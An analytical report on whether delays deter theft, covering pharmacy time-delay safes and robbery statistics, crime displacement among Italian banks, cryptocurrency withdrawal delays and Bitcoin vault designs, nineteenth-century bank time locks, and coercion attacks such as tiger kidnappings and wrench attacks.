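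Indiana's later figures are more encouraging. The state had 651 pharmacy robberies from 2009 to 2016, or about 81 a year. In 2018 it had 21, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Federal Armed Robbery Reports of Controlled Substances*. A return to normal cannot explain a fall to about a quarter of the earlier average. Nationally, pharmacy robberies fell by only about 24% between 2015 and 2018. Something durable seems to have changed in Indiana, but the safes, the guards and the prosecutions all arrived within a few years of one another, so their effects are hard to separate.

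The Canadian declines look less impressive when compared with earlier years. Toronto's 10 robberies in the first quarter of 2024 amount to about 40 a year, not far below the 49 of 2021. For every 100 robberies in Peel in 2020, the police percentages imply 334 in 2021, 1,670 in 2022, 685 in 2023 and 171 in 2024. Robberies there had fallen by about 90% from their peak but were still about 70% above their 2020 level. The pandemic may have made 2020 unusually quiet, but the safes may still have ended a wave of robberies without reducing them below their earlier level.

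In an older example from Gainesville, Florida, convenience store robberies fell from 97 in 1986 to 39 in 1987 after the city tightened its security rules. Criminologists cited this as a success, but Wellford and colleagues were less convinced after comparing longer periods. The city averaged 32.4 convenience store robberies a year from 1981 to 1985 and 28.6 from 1987 to 1990, a fall of only 12%. Robberies in the surrounding county also dropped in 1987, from 53 to 28.

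### Does the delay matter, or only the small haul?

Convenience stores adopted drop safes, which clerks can fill but not open on demand, decades before pharmacies had to install time-delay safes. In 1975 Southland, the owner of 7-Eleven, tested a security programme in what is still the only randomised experiment in this literature, according to Wellford and colleagues. The researchers, Crow and Bull, first asked 349 convicted armed robbers what made a store an attractive target. They then matched 120 stores in Southern California by past robberies and attractiveness, and assigned half at random to the programme. Those stores put up signs about how little cash they held, moved their cash drop boxes into plain view, improved the lighting, cleared posters from the windows and trained their staff.

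Over eight months the programme stores had 40 robberies, 30% fewer than the 57 in the other stores. Crow and Bull reported that this difference was statistically significant at the 2% level. That seems optimistic, because if the programme had no effect and robberies were independent, a gap at least this wide would still arise about one time in ten. Matching the stores may have made their test more precise than this calculation. The effect was largest in stores that robbers had hit often before.

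Robberies fell, but the average loss per robbery did not, perhaps because some stores ignored the rules on handling cash and 80% of the employees left during the study. If the programme worked, it probably did so more by changing what robbers expected, through the signs or the look of the store, than by reducing the amount they could take. Southland later extended the measures to its other stores and reported 65% fewer robberies over 12 years, but without a comparison group over such a long period, this is weak evidence that the measures caused the drop.

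A drop safe leaves little money in the till and puts the rest out of the clerk's reach. Either effect could deter robbers, and a pharmacy's time-delay safe also combines the two. To measure the effect of delay alone, researchers would need to compare shops with the same small amount within easy reach, where some keep more behind a delay and others keep nothing more on the premises. None of the studies that Wellford and colleagues reviewed made that comparison.

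Gainesville came closer than most places to testing whether making cash inaccessible reduces robberies. From November 1986, the city limited the money available to clerks to $50 and required drop safes, signs saying that staff could not open them, better lighting, cameras and training. Robberies kept rising until a second rule, in April 1987, required at least two clerks at night, then fell by 65% within six months. The first rule had less than five months to work, and the later fall was partly a return to normal, so the sequence does not prove that the drop safes failed, but it gives no sign that they worked quickly.

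Other studies had mixed results. In interviews with 65 convicted robbers in Florida, 25% named plenty of cash as a desirable feature of a store, while 45% named a remote location. Among 40 Gainesville stores, those with drop safes had fewer robberies. But in a sample of 107 stores across Florida, those that limited their cash had more robberies. The researcher, Hunter, suggested that some stores relied on cash limits and neglected other precautions. Stores may also have adopted the limits because robbers kept targeting them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Summary of Responses to Robbery of Convenience Stores* recommends posting the cash limit clearly but warns that some robbers distrust the signs and others don't mind a small haul.

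Evidence from Italian banks has the same problem on a larger scale. *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement* (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2019) reports the view of Marco Iaconis, head of security at the Italian Banking Association, that bank robberies fell after 2007 because more banks had vaults with time locks, which severely limited the cash tellers could reach quickly. His explanation combines delay with low cash, and the comparison again starts from a peak. Earlier research attributes a spike in robberies in 2007 to Italy's release of about 20,000 prisoners under a collective pardon in late 2006. Bank robberies in the United States also followed a strikingly similar path after 2007. Even so, Italy's fall from about 3,000 robberies a year to 51 in 2024 was far too large and lasted far too long to be only the end of a spike. The association's census of branches recorded time locks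 among 37 security measures, so researchers could in principle compare branches that adopted time locks early with those that adopted them late.

### Did the robbers go elsewhere?

A robber deterred by one pharmacy's time-delay safe can rob another pharmacy instead. This is displacement, the shift of crime to another target, place or method after someone protects the first target. It matters little to the safe's owner, but when this happens, a regulator who counts robberies only at protected pharmacies will overstate the benefit of the safes.

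Maheshri and Mastrobuoni measured how security guards, rather than time-delay safes, displaced robberies between Italian banks. Their data covered branches across the country from 2000 to 2009, with an average robbery risk of about 7% a year. Nationally, guarded branches seemed hardly safer than others because banks in dangerous districts hire more guards, so the economists compared branches within the same small area. There, a guard reduced a branch's risk by about 35% to 40%, but roughly half of the deterred robberies moved to unguarded banks nearby.

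The displacement was very local. Among banks in the same square kilometre or a smaller area, an unguarded branch's risk of robbery rose by roughly 20% when its neighbours hired guards. The economists found no clear sign of displacement over larger areas, and no significant increase in risk at neighbouring banks that already had guards. The estimate for unguarded banks is somewhat fragile, because it was nearly as large but no longer statistically significant when they used only the years before 2008.

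For pharmacies, this suggests that a rule covering every shop should displace fewer robberies than one chain's decision to protect its own. If all the pharmacies on a street have the same safe, a robber gains nothing by walking to the next one. The comparison with guards is imperfect, because a uniformed guard stands in view outside a bank, while a robber learns of a safe from a sign or by hearsay. Studies of car theft suggest that this visibility matters. Tracking devices reduced theft generally in the United States, where they were hidden, but in Mexico thieves could tell which cars had them and turned to other cars. A sign on one pharmacy's door may likewise send robbers to the pharmacy across the road.

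Some robbers also tend to stick to one kind of target. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni cite evidence from Milan that bank robbers choose another bank for their next robbery 90% of the time, although banks make up only a tenth of the businesses robbed. Pharmacy robbers who want opioids might be similarly reluctant to switch to shops that don't sell them. But these habits formed while there were still easy banks to rob, and they may not persist where every target of the same kind is protected.

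The president of Indiana's pharmacy board said that extra security sometimes led people to target different locations (Indianapolis Business Journal, 2016). The counts do not show such displacement within the state. She said Indiana had 175 robberies in 2015, 43 of them outside Marion County. In 2016 the state had 78, and Indianapolis police had recorded 43 of those part-way through the year, which leaves at most 35 for the rest of Indiana. The boundaries of the police district and the county do not match exactly, but robberies seem to have fallen both in Indianapolis and in the rest of the state.

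Displacement to other states is more plausible. The NABP, the association of American pharmacy boards, relayed a newspaper report that thieves were also targeting pharmacies elsewhere as Indiana pharmacies added guards and safes. Pharmacy Times' *Recent Pharmacy Robbery Statistics* (2017) gives national totals of 852 robberies in 2015 and 812 in 2016, with 170 of the 2015 robberies in Indiana. Robberies outside Indiana rose by 52, from 682 to 734, while Indiana's fell by about 92. If Indiana's robbers had caused the whole increase, displacement would have offset more than half of the state's decline. But the opioid market was changing in many states, and the figures don't show who committed the extra robberies. By 2018 the number outside Indiana had fallen to 626, so the increase did not last.

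There is also no good evidence that robbers moved from the chains to independent pharmacies without the safes. Of the 647 armed robberies in the DEA's figures for 2018, 540 were at chain pharmacies. Most chain stores may still have lacked time-delay safes then, since CVS had them in only five states and the District of Columbia by February 2019. Testing for displacement would mean comparing independents near protected chain stores with independents farther away, as Maheshri and Mastrobuoni did for banks. It would also require several years of robbery counts from before the safes were installed. In the example of 100 pharmacies, the 90 without safes have no robberies in the first year and about nine in the second. That increase could easily be mistaken for displacement, even though no robber changed his plans.

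Robbers could also switch to a different kind of business. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2020), citing a 2009 report, describes displacement from pharmacies to service stations over three years in which armed robbery showed no obvious overall decline. Its evidence is that pharmacies' share of robberies fell while service stations' share rose. Because shares add to 100%, a fall in pharmacy robberies would raise service stations' share even if the number of service station robberies stayed the same.

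Finally, thieves can avoid the wait by coming at night or by stealing drugs before they reach the safe. In April 2026 police near Detroit were investigating months of break-ins at family-owned pharmacies, according to WXYZ's *Police across Metro Detroit team up to investigate organized pharmacy break-ins* (2026), though no evidence links them to delay safes at other stores. In January 2026 three people attacked a driver who was unloading weight-loss drugs worth about $16,000 outside a pharmacy near Philadelphia. CBS News reported that someone had phoned the pharmacy in the preceding days to ask about delivery times. Police caught the suspects within minutes, but a safe inside the pharmacy could not have protected drugs that were still being unloaded.

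## How do exchanges and vaults delay cryptocurrency withdrawals?

A withdrawal delay protects cryptocurrency mainly by giving the owner time to notice the request and cancel it, since someone who has stolen a password or key can wait at home. Either a company or the blockchain, the cryptocurrency's shared ledger, can enforce the delay. A delay at an exchange is easy to set up, but it affects only people who go through the exchange's own withdrawal process. A delay on the blockchain applies to everyone who holds the keys, including the owner, but takes far more work to set up.

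### When an exchange enforces the wait

The American exchange Coinbase introduced a vault for bitcoin around 2014 and extended it to ether and litecoin in 2017, according to AVC's *Feature Friday* (2017). The vault is a separate account beside the customer's everyday balance. Coinbase's *Vaults* gives the steps for a withdrawal:

1. The customer enters the amount to move from the vault to the everyday balance.
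2. Coinbase emails the customer's primary and secondary addresses, and the customer approves the withdrawal there.
3. A 48-hour wait begins.
4. During the wait the customer can cancel, with immediate effect. If nobody cancels, the coins move to the everyday balance, from which the customer can send them to anyone.

A thief who has only the Coinbase password cannot get past the second step. One who also controls both email accounts can start the withdrawal delay and delete the messages that would have warned the owner. In 2017, customers could make this harder by requiring approval from all three people in a group, or from three people out of five.

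On an older help page, Coinbase told customers that its support staff could not bypass the waiting period or move the coins, even in an emergency. Without that rule, a thief could call support, pretend to be the owner and plead for an early release.

Coinbase is closing its vaults and replacing them with a setting called transfer protection. Customers can no longer create vaults or add to existing ones, and Coinbase will move the contents to their everyday balances. Existing settings will carry over automatically for anyone with at least $10,000 in a vault, and for anyone with $1,000 to $10,000 in one if that is more than half of their portfolio. Everyone else has to set up the new protection themselves, so a customer with a small vault who ignores the company's messages could lose the delay without realising it.

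Transfer protection covers the whole account. Customers can require a delay, several approvers or both for outgoing transfers, and can limit these rules to transfers above a chosen amount. The old vault delayed only the move from the vault to the everyday balance, so a thief could wait for the owner to make that move and then take the coins from the balance at once. A delay on outgoing transfers prevents that immediate withdrawal. But if the delay applies only above $5,000, a thief might send $4,900 repeatedly, unless Coinbase adds the transfers together. Customers can also keep trading under the new setting, so an intruder could still lose the owner's money in bad trades.

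### Withdrawal delays and withdrawal locks

Coinbase's 48-hour wait is a withdrawal delay because it starts when someone asks for the coins. In May 2026 Binance, another exchange, introduced a withdrawal lock called Withdraw Protection, which the owner has to switch on beforehand. Customers choose a period of one to seven days in which nobody can send coins out of the account to the blockchain, according to TechArena's *Binance introduces withdraw protection* (2026). Owners can decide in advance to permit early unlocking, which then requires both an authenticator app and a security key, a small physical device that proves who is logging in.

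Traders Union's *Binance unveils Withdraw Protection, enabling time-locked withdrawal blocks in coercion scenarios* reports that the lock cannot end early by default, but mentions an exception for orders from law enforcement. The Cryptonomist's *Binance withdraw protection lets users lock withdrawals for up to 7 days* (2026) reports the company's claim that the exchange cannot override the lock. An exception for law enforcement would contradict that claim, though a kidnapper would find it hard to use.

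A withdrawal lock works like the time lock on a bank vault, and a withdrawal delay works like the time-delay lock on a pharmacy safe. The protection a withdrawal lock gives depends on when the attacker breaks into the account. If he breaks in on the first day of a seven-day lock, he has to wait nearly a week. If he breaks in on the last evening, he waits a few hours, and if the owner has not turned the lock on, he doesn't wait at all. A 48-hour withdrawal delay makes him wait 48 hours no matter when he breaks in.

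A lock also creates no pending withdrawal for the owner to notice and cancel, so a thief who knows when it ends can wait until then. A lock is more useful against a short, foreseeable danger. Binance's security chief recommended it particularly to people visiting riskier regions, according to Value the Markets' *Binance Introduces Withdraw Protection to Combat Coercion Threats*. Kraken, another exchange, also has waiting periods, according to the same article.

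Other companies instead start the wait when a customer adds an address or asks to loosen a security setting. Gemini's *What is Withdrawal Protection* describes a setting that makes customers outside Europe wait seven days before they can send coins to a newly added address. Owners can still send coins to older addresses without this delay, but a thief has to add his own address and wait. Switching the setting off also takes seven days, so doing that first doesn't help him. Customers of the bitcoin custody company Onramp can freeze withdrawals altogether. Onramp's *How do I deactivate a Guardian setting?* says that ending the freeze takes a video check and five business days.

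| Feature | What starts the wait | Length | What a thief who breaks in today faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase vault | An approved withdrawal request | 48 hours | The full wait, during which the owner can cancel |
| Binance Withdraw Protection | The owner switching on the lock | 1 to 7 days | Whatever remains of the lock, or no wait if it is off |
| Gemini Withdrawal Protection | A new address | 7 days | The full wait before he can pay himself |
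| Onramp withdrawal freeze | A request to end the freeze | 5 business days | A video check as well as the full wait |

The financial app Revolut has a Street Mode, off by default, that delays transfers above a limit when the user is away from trusted places. After the delay, Revolut asks for another confirmation, much as some time-delay locks require a second code during the opening window. A robber who forces someone to start a transfer in the street would have to keep control of that person, or of whatever Revolut accepts as confirmation, until the delay ends.

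All these features depend on the company's systems, and a delay on customer withdrawals cannot stop attackers who move assets some other way. In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance's hot wallet, reportedly by moving assets outside the normal withdrawal process, according to CoinGape's *Coinbase Says Customer Funds Are Held in Cold Storage After Binance Hack*.

### When the blockchain enforces the wait

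Every amount of bitcoin on the ledger has a script, a short program that sets the conditions for spending it. The script can include a timelock, which blocks spending either until a fixed date (an absolute timelock) or until a set time has passed since the transaction that placed the coins under that script (a relative timelock). Vaults use relative timelocks because the countdown then begins only when someone tries to withdraw the coins, so the owner can leave them untouched for years and still have the full delay.

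Swambo, Hommel and colleagues (2020), in *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults*, designed a complete system of this kind. It has an active wallet for everyday payments, a vault for most of the coins, and a recovery wallet whose keys stay offline on several devices in different places. A withdrawal goes as follows:

1. **Trigger.** The owner, or a thief, publishes a transaction that moves coins from the vault into a delayed stage. The countdown starts when a miner, one of the computers that extend the ledger, includes this transaction in a block.
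2. **Monitoring.** A watchtower, a program running on several computers, scans the network for such transactions and alerts the owner. It usually sees the trigger before it enters a block, but a careful thief could hand it privately to a miner and so avoid notice until then.
3. **Release or cancellation.** If nobody objects, the active wallet can spend the coins once the timelock ends. If the owner did not start the withdrawal, he or the watchtower publishes a cancelling transaction, which sends the coins towards the recovery wallet without any wait.

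During the delayed stage, the script allows the coins to move if it receives

(active-wallet signatures, and at least T has passed since the trigger) or (recovery signatures)

For a 48-hour delay, T would be about 288 blocks, because Bitcoin adds a block roughly every ten minutes. The right to cancel has no time limit, so an owner who notices only after 49 hours can still save the coins if the thief has not yet spent them. But once the delay ends, the owner and the thief are racing to get a transaction into a block. Swambo and colleagues therefore advise attaching a high fee to the cancellation, since miners favour transactions that pay more.

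*Bitcoin covenants unchained* (Bartoletti, Lande and Zunino, 2020) describes a basic vault in which the owner signs the cancellation with a recovery key. It also describes a version in which cancelling returns the coins to the same vault, so the owner can try again later. In the design by Swambo and colleagues, the owner prepares and signs the cancelling transaction when the vault is created, and can then cancel quickly while the keys to the recovery wallet stay in storage. Someone who steals the prepared cancellation cannot take the coins, but can send them to the recovery wallet every time the owner tries to withdraw.

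### How to stop a thief from skipping the delay

If an ordinary key controlled the coins in the vault, a thief who stole the key would skip the step that starts the delay and send the coins directly to himself. A vault must therefore make the delayed stage the only way to withdraw the coins.

Swambo and colleagues limit how coins can leave a vault by deleting keys, which requires no change to Bitcoin. Several hardware devices create temporary keys, use them to sign the trigger and cancellation transactions, and then erase them. The owner waits until the keys are erased before depositing coins at the address they controlled. Nobody can then sign any other transaction, so the coins can leave only through the prepared trigger.

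Making sure that the temporary keys are gone is difficult, because malware or a dishonest supplier might have kept a copy. If the vault needs a signature from every device, a single successful deletion protects it, because a thief would then lack one signature. Deletions do not appear on the ledger, so an outside auditor can be certain of one only by holding some of the keys during the set-up and erasing them.

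Deletion also makes mistakes permanent. If the owner loses every copy of the trigger, nobody can ever move the coins, nor any money later sent to the old deposit address. Keeping more copies reduces the risk of losing them all but gives thieves more chances to steal one. Swambo and colleagues prioritize preventing loss, because a stolen trigger only starts the countdown. They consider the arrangement too complicated for small sums or for people without training.

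A covenant, a rule in the script about how coins may next move, would remove the need for special devices to create and erase keys. One proposal, OP_CHECKTEMPLATEVERIFY (Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 119, or BIP 119), would put a digital fingerprint of the permitted next transaction into the script. Every computer that checks the ledger would reject a transaction that did not match, and an auditor could compare the planned transactions with the fingerprint. The owner would still need a watchtower to detect that the wait had begun, because the covenant would only enforce it.

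Covenants of this kind require new rules for the whole network. Bartoletti and colleagues trace the first proposals to 2013 or earlier and note that Bitcoin Cash, a currency that split off from Bitcoin, already supports covenants. They attribute the uncertainty over whether Bitcoin will support them too mainly to its extremely cautious approach to changes.

OP_VAULT, or BIP 345, is a proposal for Bitcoin instructions made specifically for vaults. With BIP 119 alone, the owner has to fix the amounts and the next destination when he deposits the coins. OP_VAULT would let him choose the final destination when he triggers the withdrawal, without changing the delay or recovery route he had set. BIP 345 entered the public collection of Bitcoin proposals in 2024, according to Bitcoin Optech's *Vaults*, but entry does not change the network's rules, and Bitcoin does not accept OP_VAULT instructions.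 Developers have kept proposing alternatives, including new instructions in 2025 for more flexible vaults. For now, someone who wants a vault on Bitcoin has to use pre-signed transactions.

### A stolen key, hour by hour

Suppose a thief attacks at 11 p.m., while the owner is asleep, and both kinds of vault have a 48-hour delay. For the Coinbase vault, he has the owner's password and controls both email accounts. For the Bitcoin vault, he has the keys to the active wallet and a copy of the trigger transaction.

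| Hour | Coinbase vault | Bitcoin vault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The thief requests all the coins, approves the request by email and deletes the messages. The wait begins. | The thief publishes the trigger. A miner includes it in a block, and the wait begins. |
| 1 | The request is pending, and the owner is still asleep. | The watchtower has sent an alert. If it also holds the prepared cancellation, it publishes it now. |
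| 9 | The owner opens the app, sees the request and cancels it. The coins stay in the vault. | The owner sees the alert and publishes the cancellation with a high fee. |
| 10 | The owner changes his passwords. Until he does, the thief can make a new request. | A miner has confirmed the cancellation. The thief's keys no longer control the coins. |
| 48, if nobody has acted | The coins reach the everyday balance, and the thief sends them away. | The thief signs with the stolen keys and sends the coins away. |

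The main difference is that the Coinbase customer in this example has to open the app to notice the withdrawal, because the thief controls his email. A watchtower can alert the owner without his having to check, provided that it stays online and can reach him by some route the thief has not blocked. Swambo and colleagues recommend running watchtowers on several independent computers, with more than one means of contact, since a single working watchtower is enough to raise the alarm.

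A watchtower that cancels withdrawals automatically also needs a way to identify genuine ones. Before the owner publishes a trigger transaction, he must tell the watchtower which one it is in an authenticated message, or the watchtower will cancel his withdrawal.

If the owner switched on a 48-hour withdrawal lock 20 hours before the thief got in, the thief must wait 28 hours to withdraw the coins. The thief makes no withdrawal request until the lock ends, so the owner may discover the theft only after the coins have gone. Without the lock, the thief could withdraw them immediately.

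### Do vaults make theft unprofitable?

Swambo and colleagues accept that no system can rule out theft completely. They claim that the most likely attack, breaking into the active wallet, has "severely limited profitability", and that this deters thieves. Their argument rests on the withdrawal delay, the owner's power to cancel, and the division of the coins among many vaults.

Suppose an owner keeps €1 million in 20 vaults of €50,000 each and opens one at a time. A thief has stolen the keys to the active wallet and copies of all the triggers. If he publishes every trigger at once, the watchtower alerts the owner, who has 48 hours to cancel all 20 withdrawals. If the owner couldn't cancel, the thief would collect the full €1 million when the 48 hours ended, and with no delay he would have it before anyone could cancel.

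Waiting costs this thief almost nothing in itself, but he risks losing the prize. The model for bank robbers still applies if the hazard rate h is the chance that someone cancels in the next hour and the loss from arrest is zero. The attack is then worthwhile if

V e^(−hT) > c, or T < (1/h) ln(V/c)

Suppose, for illustration, that the prize V is €1 million, the attack costs c = €10,000, and the owner notices thefts at a rate h of 10% an hour. The thief's tolerable exposure is then about 46 hours. A 24-hour delay would not deter him, because he would still have a 9% chance of getting the money, worth about €91,000. A 48-hour delay would cut his chance to 0.8%, worth about €8,200, which is less than the attack costs. The delay would have to last about 92 hours if the owner were half as likely to notice in any given hour, and it would hardly deter the thief if nobody were watching.

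The wait therefore deters theft only by giving the owner time to cancel, and it deters a patient thief even less. Swambo and colleagues point out that a thief with the keys to the active wallet would do better to publish no transaction and wait for the owner to open a vault. The watchtower reports the withdrawal, but the owner expects it and has no reason to cancel. When the timelock ends, the thief tries to get his payment into a block before the owner's. The owner learns of the theft when his own payment fails.

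Dividing the coins among several vaults limits the loss in this case. The thief takes €50,000, and the owner then sends the other €950,000 to the recovery wallet. If the thief also has the triggers, he can publish them all at the moment of the theft and hope that the owner cannot cancel so many withdrawals in time. The owner's power to cancel them within 48 hours protects the rest of the money. If the owner had kept everything in one vault, the patient thief could have taken the whole €1 million despite the delay and the watchtower.

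Theft can still be profitable when a vault limits how much a thief can take. If an attack costs €10,000, a patient thief who is sure of winning the race gains €40,000. To make the theft unprofitable, the owner would need more than 100 vaults of less than €10,000 each. Swambo and colleagues acknowledge that using many small vaults raises transaction fees and adds work each time the owner creates a vault. The owner can also open vaults less often, which reduces how much a thief can take before someone notices but leaves less money available for ordinary payments.

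Small vaults, like a delay on a safe, deter a thief only if he expects them. If he discovers them after stealing the keys, he has already done the work of breaking in, and trying to take €50,000 requires little more effort.

Swambo and colleagues support their claim by working through combinations of stolen keys and transactions, and they have no data on how thieves behave. Their analysis assumes that the owner sets everything up correctly and that all operators are honest, and it does not cover operators whom an attacker deceives. It also depends on the recovery wallet being secure. Someone who has stolen the recovery keys could send a false alarm and take the coins when the owner moves them there.

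According to Bitcoin Optech, some vault designs let an owner who detects a theft in time permanently destroy the coins as a last resort, instead of sending them to a safe address. The thief would get nothing even if the safe address were compromised, but the owner would also lose everything in that vault. A thief who doubts that the owner would destroy the coins may attack anyway.

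## Can a delay endanger the person who holds the key?

A thief who cannot bypass a delay with a stolen key or password may seize the owner instead. A coercion attack is the use of violence or threats to make a key holder hand over assets. A delay can discourage such attacks, because the victim cannot hand over the assets at once. It can also prolong them, because an attacker who decides to wait must hold the victim until the delay ends. American bankers experienced both effects in the nineteenth century.

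### Why banks bought time locks

By the late 1860s many banks had combination locks that few burglars could defeat in a single night, so some burglars went to the cashier's house and made him open the safe. The judge in *Yale Lock Manuf'g Co. and Others v. Norwich Nat. Bank*, an 1881 patent case in the federal circuit court in Connecticut, dated these "masked burglaries" from 1866. According to *Short-lived time lock companies*, a collector's history, some burglars killed the cashier afterwards or shut him in the vault, where he might suffocate before anyone found him.

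James Sargent, a lockmaker in Rochester, New York, first tried requiring two people to open the vault. His patent of December 1868, described in the Hagley Museum's catalogue, let a bank give each of them a different combination, so that burglars who seized only one person could not get in. Sargent pointed out in a later patent that burglars could seize both.

In that later patent he put a time lock and a combination lock on the same bolts. The time lock held the door shut until a preset hour in the morning, and the combination lock guarded it during the day. Burglars who forced a bank officer to dial the combination at night would still face a closed door. According to the Connecticut court, this happened in Great Barrington, where burglars forced someone to undo the combination lock, heard the time lock ticking and gave up. This is only one case, and the companies that sold these locks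 had good reason to publicise such successes.

Time locks had existed since at least 1831, but bankers disliked a lock that kept them out too. The kidnappings changed their minds, according to Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*. *A brief history of the time lock industry* reports that Sargent's company sold a time lock from 1874 for about $400, which could be as much as the safe cost. Banks that had one advertised it prominently.

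### What the burglars did next

Outlook's *Safe Makers and Safe Breakers*, a popular article from 1929, reports that after banks adopted time locks, attacks on bank employees in their homes dwindled and eventually stopped. Burglars went back to attacking the safe, with drills and gunpowder, then dynamite, then nitroglycerine. Around 1912, safe makers introduced a steel door that resisted all of these, and robbers then came in the daytime, when the time lock was off. The article counts 1,033 daylight hold-ups of American banks from 1912 to 1924, compared with perhaps eight or ten in the previous 27 years.

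The sequence is plausible, but the article is a weak source for it. The earlier figure is the writer's guess, and cars spread in the same years as the new doors, making escape easier. The article also dates the robbery of the Manhattan Savings Institution in New York to 1876, but the New-York Tribune's report, reproduced in *Manhattan Savings Institution (New York, NY)*, is from October 1878. Time locks had by then been on general sale for four years. Masked burglars handcuffed the janitor and his wife, forced him to give up the keys and the combination, and took nearly $3 million in securities and money. So burglars were still coercing key holders after many banks had bought time locks.

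Burglars could also have combined coercion with force. In *Newbury and Others v. Fowler*, a patent case of 1886, a federal court in Illinois accepted that dynamite or heavy blows against the door could break a time lock's delicate clockwork and release the bolts. A combination forced out of a cashier would then open the safe. The inventor, Henry Newbury, had designed an extra catch that the shock would set off. There was no evidence that any burglar had yet tried the method.

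### The argument from inability

Sargent's reasoning applies to any delay. Threatening someone pays only if he can do something for the attacker, so if he cannot open the safe, there is no point in threatening him. The argument depends on four premises:

1. The attacker knows about the delay before he attacks.
2. He believes that the victim has no way to end it early.
3. He is unable or unwilling to hold the victim until it ends.
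4. Neither the victim nor anyone else can give him something else worth having.

A delay can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about it, and the victim then has to explain to an armed man that the money isn't available yet. Banks and pharmacies can post signs about their delays, but a private owner of cryptocurrency who did the same would reveal that he had coins worth stealing. Attackers often know a lot about such owners already. CertiK's *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026), a report by a company that sells blockchain security, describes gangs who combine leaked customer records, tax data and public wallet activity to find a target's address, family and likely wealth. Because most withdrawal delays are optional, attackers may learn from this information how much an owner has but not that he can't move it that day.

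A robber may also think the delay is a lie. On 7 September 1876 three members of the James-Younger gang entered the First National Bank in Northfield, Minnesota, and ordered the acting cashier, Joseph Heywood, to open the safe. He told them that a time lock was on. According to Huntington's 1895 history *Robber and Hero*, they called him a liar, beat him with a revolver, cut his neck and fired a shot close to his head. The last robber to leave shot him dead. Heywood had been bluffing, as the safe door was closed and bolted but nobody had turned the dial to lock it.

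The *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, a short history by the OCC, the US bank regulator, states that the robbers believed Heywood and never tried the door. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the robbers seem to have believed that the safe was locked, but not that Heywood was unable to open it. They had some reason to doubt him, since it was two in the afternoon, when a bank's time lock would normally be off. The bluff saved about $15,000, and the gang left with $26.70.

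The bluff alone does not explain Heywood's death. Townspeople were already shooting at the gang outside, and Huntington considered the killing an act of revenge by a drunken man who knew he had failed. But the robbers did keep hurting Heywood to test the claim that there was a time lock, whereas the burglars at Great Barrington could hear the clock for themselves.

### Violence during the wait

Pharmacy staff worry that a robber will believe them about the delay and stay anyway. Jakleen Abdelmalak, a Mississauga pharmacist who knew of robberies at shops with time-delay safes, told insauga that robbers are often anxious when they come in. If the safe doesn't open, they may suspect that she has called the police, and they may hurt someone. Kamal Dullat, who owns a pharmacy in Calgary, also worried about armed men waiting for his new safe to open. The Alberta College of Pharmacy's *The impact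 of a time-delayed safe on security* (2022) reports that results from British Columbia and the United States reassured him.

Aisha Okasha, another Calgary pharmacist in the same article, calmed her assistant and a customer during a robbery by promising that the three armed robbers would get whatever they wanted and then leave. They left in about three minutes. She could not have made that promise about narcotics locked in a time-delay safe. She still ordered one the next day, presumably because she cared more about avoiding another robbery than about being able to end one quickly.

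Police reply that the fears are mistaken. Detective David Green of Edmonton told the Alberta College of Pharmacy that history and evidence show no escalation of violence, and that in most cases the robbers give up and leave. He asked whether staff would rather have no robbery or "a pleasant robbery experience". When CBS News asked CVS whether robbers in Illinois might turn violent instead of waiting, the company did not answer directly. It said the safes were there to keep employees safe, and gave figures for the fall in robberies.

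Fewer robberies may well mean fewer injuries, but the number of injuries also depends on how dangerous each robbery is:

injuries = attempted robberies × average injuries per attempt

If the safes halve the number of attempts, injuries fall unless each remaining attempt becomes at least twice as dangerous. If the safes caused all of the 83% drop in Vancouver, each attempt would have to become about six times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely, so the safes probably protect staff overall wherever they deter many robbers. But a modest rise in violence could outweigh the benefit if they deter only a few.

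Neither Green nor CVS gave any figures on injuries. The foiled robberies in the news, such as those in Richmond Hill and North Salt Lake, mostly ended without injury, but police and shops have more reason to publicise these than the ones that went badly. A useful study would compare injuries per attempted robbery in shops with and without the safes, including attempts in which the robber left with nothing. Even then, a higher injury rate would not prove that waiting makes robbers violent. Signs may deter the calmer, more calculating robbers, and the desperate ones who still come may be more dangerous with or without a delay.

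### Waiting with a hostage

A gang that seizes an employee at home can spend most of the wait out of sight, while a robber in a shop is exposed to everyone who walks in. With a time lock, the gang also knows in advance when the wait will end. In 1932, five robbers entered the home of M. C. Mott, an officer of a bank in Illinois, at 2 a.m. and took him, his wife, her sister and four children to the bank. The newspaper report *Whole Family Kidnapped* says the robbers threatened him repeatedly before accepting that he did not know the combination, and that he told them about a time lock. They held the family for six hours before emptying the vault of $3,000, so the wait prolonged the danger to seven people without saving the money.

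Criminals have continued to use this method. In 1998 two men kidnapped a bank employee and her family in Escondido, California, drove them around in a van all night and took them to the bank in the morning to get into the vault, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kidnappers Hold Family Hostage Overnight, Then Rob Bank* (1998). The men may have been waiting for a time lock or just for the bank to open. Nobody was physically injured, and the robbers escaped with a large sum.

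In Ireland and Britain people call this a tiger kidnapping, which means seizing one or more people to force someone else to hand over valuables. RANE's *Ireland the latest tiger kidnapping trend* (2006) describes a supermarket manager in Dundalk whom kidnappers held overnight and drove to his store the next morning. In February 2009 six masked men held the family of a Bank of Ireland employee, Shane Travers, at gunpoint overnight and told him to deliver €7 million, according to Alcatraz East's *Bank of Ireland Tiger Kidnapping*. An employee in that position has a strong reason not to alert the police, which makes waiting less risky for the robbers. A time-delay lock that added another 15 minutes would make little difference to a gang that had already waited all night.

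The formula for tolerable exposure shows how much longer kidnappers should be willing to wait if they have a hiding place. Suppose, for illustration, that they want €1 million, would regard arrest as a combined loss of €300,000, and have spent €20,000 on a house, a van and a crew. If the chance of discovery is 2% a minute, as in the bank robbery example, they should wait only about 70 minutes. If it is 1% an hour, they should be willing to wait nearly six days, or about two weeks if they want €10 million. At that lower risk, a seven-day delay would deter the €1 million attack but not the €10 million one.

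### How common are attacks on cryptocurrency owners?

Coercion attacks on cryptocurrency owners are also called wrench attacks, after a webcomic about beating a password out of someone with a wrench. CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* counts 72 verified attacks worldwide in 2025, up 75% from 41 in 2024. Kidnappings rose from 15 to 25 and physical assaults from 4 to 14. In the first half of 2026, CertiK counted 52 attacks, up from 39 in the same period of 2025, and home invasions rose from 1 to 20.

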